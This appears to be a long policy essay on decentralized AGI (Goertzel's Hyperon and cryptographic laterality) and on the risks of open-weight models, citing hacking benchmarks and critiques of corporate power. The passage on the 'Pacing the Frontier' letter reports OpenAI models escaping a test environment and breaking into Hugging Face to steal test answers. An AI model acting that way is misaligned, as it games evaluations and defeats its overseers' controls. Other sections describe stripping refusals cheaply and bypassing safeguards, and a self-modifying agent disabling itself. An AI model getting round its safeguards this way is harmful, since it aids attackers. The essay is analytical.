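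Goertzel wants Hyperon to run on large numbers of ordinary computers. If it does, inspectors will have no giant data centre to use as a chokepoint. He presents this as a fact everyone must adapt to, but his own project would help make it true. If the strongest AI still needs giant data centres, as it does now, governments will keep a means of control that he assumes they will lose.

He calls forkability the crux. Someone who copied the network's software would get the code but not the other members, their constantly updated shared knowledge or the records of who is trustworthy. As more people joined, the network would improve faster and leave the copy further behind. A copier would therefore get less than they would from a full set of weights, but this protection has an obvious gap, since a thief might also copy what the network has learned.

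### The part worth protecting

Goertzel tries to close that gap in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. He argues that the network's most valuable knowledge lies in inference control, the choice of which reasoning step to take next. A program trying to work out why a drug has stopped helping a patient could look into the dose, the patient's diet, a gene or the pharmacy's records, and each fact leads to dozens more. Computers follow logical steps easily, but choosing the few that help answer the question is hard, and no one has a formula for it.

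Hyperon would have to learn this skill from experience. It would reason slowly and badly at first, keep the patterns that worked and use them to guide its next attempts. A network that had done this in biology, finance and software could combine the patterns into more general ones. Goertzel expects the combined skill to exceed that of any separate part, so a thief who took over one computer working on biology would get only a narrow version of it.

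The thief could still steal the combined patterns if they were stored in one file. Goertzel's solution, which he calls cryptographic laterality, is to split them among many computers that would use them without ever reassembling them. He relies on two established cryptographic techniques, secret sharing and secure multiparty computation.

### How to split a secret and still use it

Secret sharing divides a number among several people so that a large enough group can recover it but a smaller group learns nothing about it. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 14 becomes 3.

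Suppose the secret is 5. A dealer picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and writes down the line 5 + 3x. Three computers each receive one point on it:

- At x = 1 the line gives 8, so the first share is 8.
- At x = 2 it gives 11, so the second share is 0.
- At x = 3 it gives 14, so the third share is 3.

The dealer then destroys the line. Any two of the computers can rebuild it, because two points determine a line. The value goes from 8 at the first share to 0 at the second, so the slope is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret.

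One computer can't do this alone. The first computer's data shows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, or 6 with a slope of 2, and each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. To require three computers, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The method extends to any number of computers.

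Secure multiparty computation lets the computers calculate with their shares without pooling them. If they had to pool the shares each time they needed the secret, a thief could steal it then. Suppose the same three computers also hold shares of a second secret, 4, from the line 4 + 2x. Those shares are 6, 8 and 10. Each computer adds its two shares, and the results are 3, 8 and 2. These are shares of 9, the sum of the two secrets, but no computer has learned either secret.

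Multiplication is harder and requires the computers to exchange messages, so long calculations are slow. But with addition and multiplication, the computers can build almost any program. Barak's lecture notes connect this technique with what he calls "the fundamental theorem of cryptography" and treat familiar tools such as encryption as special cases. The technique is secure only while an attacker controls fewer than a set number of participants. It also protects only the calculation, so whoever sees the answer can still draw conclusions from it.

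In Goertzel's network, the control patterns would exist only as shares. A group of computers would jointly compute a program's next step and return a narrow instruction, such as to look up a certain fact, merge two conclusions or refuse the task. Because this takes a lot of computing, most reasoning would run in the ordinary way on single machines. More dangerous questions would require larger groups. A harmless question might need no group, while one that touched on biology, chemistry and security might need the agreement of several trusted computers from each field, along with independent checkers.

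Goertzel wants the people who run the network to need one another for the reasoning as well as the cryptography, and he proposes a measure of this called essential laterality. A piece of reasoning has essential laterality of at least k if hiding any set of fewer than k of its essential computers or sources makes it unlikely that anyone could reproduce the conclusion. Read literally, this means that losing even one essential computer would probably prevent anyone from reproducing the conclusion. That would hinder thieves, but it would also hinder the network itself, because computers often go offline. Secret sharing can allow for absences, as the two-out-of-three case does, but each spare share gives a thief another machine to attack.

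### The danger line

It isn't enough for a stolen copy to be much weaker than the network. Suppose a test scored ability at dangerous tasks, and a system became capable of catastrophe at 50. If the network scored 1,000 and a thief could take a tenth of its ability, the copy would score 100, twice the dangerous level. Goertzel therefore sets a stricter target:

best stealable copy < danger line < whole network

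The left side includes anything an attacker could steal or rebuild with a given budget and time, such as public code, records of past reasoning, the contents of captured computers, and models trained to imitate the network. Every such copy must stay below the line, but the whole network can be far above it.

This target is harder to meet than the first essay's claim that copies will fall behind. The danger line doesn't rise as the network improves, so a thief must be limited to a shrinking share of the network's ability, from less than 5 percent at a score of 1,000 to less than half of one percent at 10,000. Growth widens the network's lead over the thief, but it also makes each stolen fraction more dangerous. Nobody knows where the line is, and it probably differs between fields such as hacking and biology.

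Goertzel argues that the protection needn't make the system much less capable. There are many good ways to reason about a hard problem, so designers can choose whichever method within a small margin of the best is hardest to copy. The loss then never exceeds that margin. The logic is sound, but it assumes that at least one of the nearly best methods is hard to copy. Goertzel hasn't yet built a system as capable as he hopes to, and whether the assumption would hold for one is an empirical question.

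### What Goertzel concedes

The most serious technical weakness is imitation. An attacker who can't steal the control patterns can use distillation, training another model on the network's answers. The July open letter defended that practice, but Goertzel's plan depends on preventing it. He would limit how much each answer reveals, restrict the number of questions, watch for suspicious users and make the patterns depend on information that keeps changing. But a network that sells useful answers to many customers will also give a patient attacker plenty to learn from.

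Authorized users could also request something harmful. Goertzel says that splitting the controller does nothing to prevent this, so the network would still need to screen tasks and refuse some. An attacker might also register thousands of fake members and use them to make up the whole group that must approve a dangerous task. To prevent this, the network needs a reliable way to tell which members are real, which is difficult when anyone can join.

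The protection would also be weakest at the start, before the network had built up much knowledge that a thief would struggle to reproduce. If its abilities grew faster than its defences, someone could take a dangerous copy during this period. A programmer's simple mistake could also expose the network. Goertzel warns that a single log recording the patterns in readable form could ruin the whole scheme. A practitioner in an ACM Queue discussion said the security of multiparty computation depends on mathematics rather than hardware, but the mathematics doesn't protect against such a log.

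Engineered biology troubles him most. He imagines a small group using an AI one-tenth as intelligent as the network to design a pathogen that kills most of humanity while the group hides in a bunker. The network could be better than its attackers at almost everything and still lose, because they need only a brief advantage in one field, and a pathogen can't be recalled once released. He replies that closed laboratories can't reliably prevent this either, since spies and rivals will find out how their systems work. That criticism is fair, but he gives little weight to the value of delay. Keeping a system secret for two years could give governments time to improve vaccines and screening.

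Goertzel also admits that a determined state might rebuild much of the network's ability elsewhere. He says he has no proven way to govern the network, and he calls good governance a design goal rather than a guarantee. According to DL News, the plans for ASI:Chain include time locks, which delay changes, and votes by token holders to choose the chain's operators. Large holders could come to dominate those votes, and dissatisfied members would be unable to leave with a complete copy of the network.

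### Shapira's objections

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast about the risk of human extinction from AI, Shapira questioned whether decentralized power would stay in balance. If many independent groups have AI far more capable than people, he asked, what stops one of them from trying to conquer the rest? He argued that chips can improve on separate "islands" without hurting anybody, but systems that are good at achieving goals act in the same world and will get in one another's way.

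Goertzel answered that advanced AI systems could exchange knowledge so freely that they would form something between a society and a single mind. He expected them to cooperate because cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. He thought a rogue system was more likely earlier, when AI has reached human level but not gone far beyond it, and people will try to use it for their own ends. Shapira's objection is therefore strongest in the same period that worries Goertzel. The efficiency of cooperation doesn't settle whether AI systems would cooperate, since humans also gain from cooperation and still fight wars.

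The outcome then depends on the values of the systems in the network, because a network can make theft harder without making those systems kinder. Goertzel believes that developers can build a compassionate AI and that, once it is intelligent enough, it will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. He told Shapira that he has a mathematical argument for this, but it works only for systems with very large resources. He has no proof for systems near human level, and he is not convinced that an AI that began with bad values would acquire good ones.

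OmegaClaw, an agent that Goertzel's team built with Hyperon's tools, can rewrite its own code while it talks to a user. It has sometimes disabled itself by doing so, and sometimes done the wrong thing because it misunderstood what people wanted. The team now has it test changes on a clone first. Goertzel says the system isn't intelligent enough to be dangerous, and these failures are ordinary for a prototype, but they show how much work remains before anyone could trust such a system to improve itself.

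Goertzel, asked whether he would speed up or slow down all AI research, chose to speed it up, partly because he expects his own team to reach AGI first. He defends decentralization by comparing it with the likely alternative, in which Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each control a powerful early AGI. He would rather see many groups in every country use it for their own aims. But many groups with separate systems would be closer to the free spread of open weights that he rejects in his essay than to one shared network.

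### A core that users cannot keep

A core that nobody can copy whole is no longer open in the usual sense. Hyperon's code is public, and anyone could help run the network or build on it, but no one could have a full copy of the most valuable thing it had learned. A company would build applications by connecting to the network. The hospital software firm, for instance, could do most of the reasoning on each hospital's own servers and use the network for difficult choices. Goertzel told Shapira that a professional customer might pay $500 a month for an assistant built this way, and that the system would convert the payment into tokens behind the scenes. He has a commercial interest in the plan, since SingularityNET set aside a stock of tokens for its own development. The alliance's tokens had a market value of $541 million at the time of the debate.

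The hospital firm would be more secure than Anthropic's customers were in June 2026, because one letter to one company couldn't switch off a network with operators in many countries. But it would be less secure than a firm with its own copy of a model's weights, because the network's members could vote to raise the price, restrict certain uses or exclude customers from a particular country.

The network also weakens privacy, because it has to check people's questions for suspicious patterns to stop imitation and abuse. A dissident planning a protest would again depend on others not to read or record what she asks. She could avoid this by using only the public parts of Hyperon on her own laptop, but she would lose the network's best abilities. Cryptography might let the network check a question without any operator reading it, but that would slow down an already slow process.

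The plan also conflicts with Goertzel's own demand for observability. In his first essay he promises thinking that anyone can inspect, but in his second he proposes hiding the patterns that determine what the system will think about next, so that no one, whether thief or safety researcher, can read them in full. He would keep records of who approved each decision and use proofs that reveal selected facts about the hidden patterns. Researchers could examine many individual decisions this way, but they would find it much harder to detect a secret loyalty of the kind that Davidson and colleagues fear, because they couldn't take the controller apart.

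### Software still in testing

All of this assumes that Hyperon will become one of the most capable AI systems in the world. The split controller would also run on ASI:Chain, which is still being tested. The ASI Alliance, a group of blockchain projects that includes SingularityNET, released early versions of Hyperon and ASI:Chain to developers in November 2025. It is separate from the AI Alliance behind Project Tapestry. On December 8, 2026, SingularityNET announced a public test version of the chain and offered the first 100 places in a trial of Omega Hive, a platform for teams of Hyperon agents.

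The trial offers some support for the claim about observability. When an Omega agent makes a mistake, users can find the belief that caused it, see who contributed that belief and how confident the agent was, and correct it. The software combines two views only if their evidence is independent, so several sources that repeat one another can't raise its confidence. One agent has worked with about 60 researchers since February 2026, and its records are public. These features would be useful in any AI system, but they show only the symbolic part of the agent's reasoning, and the language model that works alongside it is still as hard to interpret as any other.

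There is much less evidence about Hyperon's ability, and no published test appears to show it matching the leading models. SingularityNET quotes Goertzel as saying that Omega Hive has been very valuable in his own research and needs less supervision than the coding agents he used before, though it is "not yet a human-level AGI". Earlier in the year, he told Shapira that OmegaClaw's advantages didn't necessarily show up on benchmarks. A founder's experience with his own product is a weak substitute for a test, and Goertzel has been too hopeful before. In the late 2000s he gave talks on how to reach human-level AGI within ten years, though he said this depended on a serious effort, which he says the world didn't make.

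OmegaClaw also gets much of its ability from standard language models. Goertzel told Shapira that human-level AGI will probably require better ones, and he hopes to make them with predictive coding, a training method that would let a model keep learning while people use it. Until that works, the network protects only the reasoning software around a language model. The owner of a closed model can withdraw it from the network, and an attacker can download an open-weights model and remove its safeguards without using the network.

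## The case that an open core arms bad actors

Critics of open release say the main defect of the two-layer proposal is that bad actors can bypass the application layer. Companies put many of their safeguards in that layer because they deal with their customers there. The hospital software firm can check who its users are, record what they ask, block requests unrelated to medicine and close the account of anyone who misuses the tool. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download the core model the firm started from, and none of the firm's precautions will apply.

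A company that sells a closed model controls both the core and the application layer, so every customer must use its safeguards. With an open core, whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to keep. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that organisations running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), have to handle access controls, logging and monitoring themselves. A hospital will set up these safeguards to protect its patients, but a criminal can run the same model without them.

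### Which safeguards survive a download

| Safeguard | How it works | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. | Partly survives. The holder would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. |
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. | Present in the copy, but the holder can remove them. |
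| Input and output filters | Separate programs check each question and answer. | Lost, because the holder can run the model without them. |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. | Lost, because the developer can't see the conversations. |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off people who misuse the model. | Lost, because the holder needs no account. |
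| Recall | The developer withdraws a dangerous model or replaces it with a safer one. | Lost for every copy already made. |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, gives a similar account of what is lost in an open release. It adds that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

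In August 2026, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Because the screening and monitoring protect only the service that Z.ai runs, someone with a private copy faces just the trained refusals.

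Those refusals are weak even before anyone tries to remove them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without an openly malicious framing, and it never refused. A security tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing, so a model that judges only the wording of a request will often help both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone running it privately could also remove the refusals.

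*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells only closed models, so they were comparing a competitor's product with their own. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026), who usually argues for running models at home, writes that removing the refusals altogether costs about $1,200.

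Data filtering holds up better than the other safeguards because the model never learned the material. It suits biology fairly well, since much of the most dangerous knowledge is in a limited number of specialised papers. It is less useful against hacking because the skills needed to attack a program are largely those needed to write and repair one, so filtering them out would also make the model a worse programming assistant.

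A model can also learn to hack without reading about it. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 further practice in simulated workspaces and rewarding it for completing tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai wanted the model to get better at finding flaws but did not intend it to improve so much at exploiting them. Filtering the original training text would not have prevented that improvement.

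### Why nobody can undo a release

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for every customer on the day it received the government's letter. Z.ai could take GLM-5.3 off its website just as quickly, but that would not affect the copies people already have. They can share those copies and run them unseen on private machines, so a legal ban would not stop the people who worry critics most.

The developer also can't repair an open model's safeguards once people have downloaded it. When somebody finds a way around a closed model's filters, the company can fix them for all its customers at once. An open model's developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

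An open model can also become more dangerous after its release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training an existing model without changing its design, and the company reports that this raised the model's score on a test of building attacks from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Few groups could match Z.ai's staff and computing power, but a government or a rival laboratory could. Safety tests before a release therefore measure only what the model can do at that point, which may be much less than what someone could later train it to do.

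A developer who is unsure about a model has a reason to wait, because they can still publish the weights next year but can't take them back once they're public. In the meantime, though, the dissident has no private assistant, and the hospital firm has to rent from a supplier that can cut it off.

A released model can also become less dangerous over time. If software makers repair the flaws that a 2026 model can find, the model will be less useful to attackers in 2028. This helps little in biology, where vulnerabilities are much harder to repair.

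### Many holders with a small chance each

Open release could be dangerous even if almost everyone who downloads a model is harmless. Suppose 10,000 people or groups hold a very capable model, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that a particular holder doesn't cause one is 0.99999. The chance that none of them does is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.905. That leaves a 9.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe:

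1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

With 100,000 holders, the chance would be 63 percent. With 10,000 holders and a 1 in a million chance each, it would be about 1 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the number of holders and the chance for each one, and nobody knows either number. The calculation therefore shows how small risks add up, but it can't be used as a forecast.

The argument also works if only a few holders are dangerous. If 9,990 of them would never cause a catastrophe and the other ten each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, the overall chance would still be about 9.6 percent. Critics therefore need to believe only that a few dangerous people will be among those who can get the model, and the developer can't keep them out of a public download.

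The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model can help cause a catastrophe, and that if it can, each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Each holder's overall chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the total chance of a catastrophe falls to about 6.3 percent, because there is a 9 in 10 chance that the model can't help any of them. The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from a near miss and improves the world's defences.

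It also measures total risk rather than marginal risk. If the same 10,000 holders would each have had a 0.8 in 100,000 chance using other tools, the total risk without the release would already be 7.7 percent, and the release would add less than two percentage points.

Practical barriers limit how many people can run an open model themselves. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up roughly 750 gigabytes at one byte each, far more memory than a laptop has. A lone teenager would struggle to run it at home, but a criminal group could rent a suitable server. A single careless hosting company could also offer an unguarded copy to thousands of people who could never run the model themselves.

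Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in 2019 with his "vulnerable world" hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asked readers to imagine that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and no police force could watch everybody, so cities would not survive for long.

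Critics of open weights fear that a sufficiently capable model would make some other weapon just as easy to build. Under the hypothesis, a world that can't restrain small groups is in serious trouble if such a technology appears, but the hypothesis doesn't predict whether AI will lead to one.

Bostrom's possible remedies included much more extensive surveillance and stronger global government, and he recognised that these could lead to tyranny. Supporters of an open core also fear tyranny, but from a few closed developers. By the same calculation, a company with sole control of a model and a 1 in 10 chance of using it to seize power would pose about the same risk as the 10,000 holders. The case against open release is strongest if the few who would control a closed model are much more trustworthy than this hypothetical company, or if other institutions can restrain them.

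### Hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

There is more public evidence about hacking than about any other dangerous AI ability, because researchers can test it safely on simulated targets. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, security researchers worried that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to get, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

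AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen suited a technically minded beginner, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

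The longer test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. From both tests, AISI estimated the capability gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

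The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Lower prices let an attacker make more attempts. An attacker searching for flaws on a private machine can fail many times without alerting a victim or a model provider, so even a low success rate may be enough.

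CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. It judged the model's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its general ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. But the gap looked larger on the hardest tasks. In ExploitBench, a test by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with one known flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 such flaws, and the score is the share of possible steps towards full control that the model achieves. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent.

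The British and American institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, before its weights came out in late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model had passed GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

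Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, and its safeguards didn't block the attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Their simulation had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run network would be harder to attack. The institutes tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers would have had more trouble getting the same help from those models, and critics of open release care about this difference.

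### The jump with GLM-5.3

A few weeks later, GLM-5.3's results made Kimi K3's much less reassuring. The scores below come from different testers, so they aren't exactly comparable.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
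| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |

Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly match those from the joint government test, which makes its score for GLM-5.3 more believable. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat every closed model on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them. It reported a score of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5.

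In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues compared it with GLM-5.3 in September. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

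These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the study supports calling the two models roughly equal on these tests, though not necessarily at everything. Anthropic's *exploit evals* reports that Mythos Preview had earlier built full attacks for 21 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. A count of successful attempts doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 can do so for as many different flaws.

One of the researchers also let GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular web browser, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is a single case that Anthropic chose to report, but it is better evidence of practical danger than another benchmark score would be, because it involved real software and new flaws.

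Testers without Anthropic's commercial interest also found a large jump in hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security firm Irregular gave an open Chinese AI model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it still trailed the leading closed ones. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which might be a nuisance to a criminal but would also make the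 model riskier for an honest company to use.

### How long the gap is

Estimates of the capability gap between open and closed models depend on which models are compared and which test is used. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading closed models in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The comparison with Mythos Preview suggests a shorter gap, since Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights in late August, four to five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

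| Open model | Ability | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

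The gap between open and closed models in hacking has probably narrowed since 2025, but these figures don't show that it is still narrowing. Closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that its July results didn't predict whether open models would match it. GLM-5.3, an open model, then matched part of that jump.

The gap between closed and open models matters for safety mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. If the gap stays at six months, anyone can download a model with each new dangerous ability six months after a closed model first acquires it. Defenders with early access can use that time to find and fix flaws, but organisations that are slow to install the fixes will still be exposed when the open model is released.

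### Biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons, although many critics fear them more. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions, the model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Known tricks for getting past refusals often made its answers less detailed.

The test measured whether the model would answer and how much it wrote, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would therefore be rated unsafe even though it would be of little use to a terrorist. The results show that the safeguards are weak, but not how much a malicious user would gain.

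On CAISI's graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and the closed model Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On problems at the level of international science olympiads, they scored 74.5 and 83.0. Open models therefore seem close to closed ones in scientific knowledge. But this is only indirect evidence of whether they could help someone make a pathogen, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a written test doesn't measure. AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

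The many-actors argument applies most clearly here, because one success could harm people everywhere. The evidence about what models add is also weakest here. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model has to weigh a severe harm whose probability is very uncertain, and could not undo a wrong decision to publish.

### Whether restraint would work

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries more about models that criminals can run privately than about stronger ones behind a company's controls. He describes criminals checking in only occasionally on teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them. A company that hosts a closed model might notice such a campaign in its records and shut the accounts, but nobody outside the gang sees the requests sent to a private copy.

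A commentary in Lawfare accepts that the danger is real but calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private systems. Supporters of open models add that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, 2026 (Nathan Lambert's analysis, cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But the model had been out for little more than a month, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

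Delay can still be worthwhile even if everyone eventually gets the ability. The stronger practical objection is that no single developer or country can delay it for long. If American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese companies could continue, and attackers could download their models just as easily. Every laboratory near the frontier would have to show restraint, and Z.ai's two-week delay falls far short of that.

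Judging each release only by its marginal risk ignores how small increases in risk add up. Once GLM-5.3 is public, a rival can truthfully argue that publishing an equally capable model adds little danger, and that a slightly better one adds only a little more. The next developer can then make the same argument by comparing its model with that one. Each release may look acceptable compared with the last, yet together they may make a very dangerous ability available to everyone without any developer having decided that the whole increase was safe.

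## The case that an open core leaves power where it was

Some critics share the worry about concentrated power but doubt that publishing models does much to disperse it. The hospital software firm, for example, still has to rent chips, possibly from a company that sells a competing product to the same hospitals. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this argument in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed*, which Nature published in 2024. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and build on an open model. But making and selling AI on a large scale also takes data, labour, programming tools and computing power, and a few companies control most of these. They conclude that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power in AI, and that large companies often talk about openness in ways that increase it.

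Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares AI with operating systems, a market Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate even though free alternatives have existed for decades. The comparison is accurate for laptops and phones, but free systems are dominant on servers, and much of this dispute is about which of those markets AI will resemble. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants the world to stop short of AGI and superintelligence, so he would oppose an open version of either even if it did spread power.

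### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, four days after the Open Weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown.

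Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the workers and found that they wanted the option of a slowdown, with a neutral party to check that every company kept to it. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test.

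More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 at Google (about 2 percent).

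Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the two letters fit together, even though one group wants models to spread and the other wants a way to restrain them. Ordinary models would spread through workplaces and government agencies, while a small circle of companies kept the strongest models and helped write the rules for them. He doesn't claim that anyone planned this. Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the Open Weights letter, and many of their employees signed the other one. A company can profit from selling the computing that widespread AI requires and still keep its best model to itself.

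Scott also expects safety rules to favour large companies. Expensive testing and reporting could shut out universities and small developers, and regulators would depend on the largest companies for expertise. This could happen, but the letter contains no rules, and governments could write rules that apply only to the most expensive training runs. The overlap in signatories shows that a company can benefit from both policies, but not that either letter will produce the industry he describes.

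His standard is also higher than that of most supporters of an open core. He wants the public, and the workers who label data and check models' answers, to have a say in how companies build and use AI. An open model could halve a hospital's costs and still not meet this standard, because neither the patients nor the workers would gain a say. He doesn't explain how public or worker control would work.

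Anthropic's response to the Open Weights letter supports his argument better than the employees' letter does. According to Willison, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, but he called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". His stated concerns were authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological attacks. Smaller developers use distillation to catch up, so a crackdown would probably help the leaders stay ahead, whatever the reason for it.

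### Eight components and who controls them

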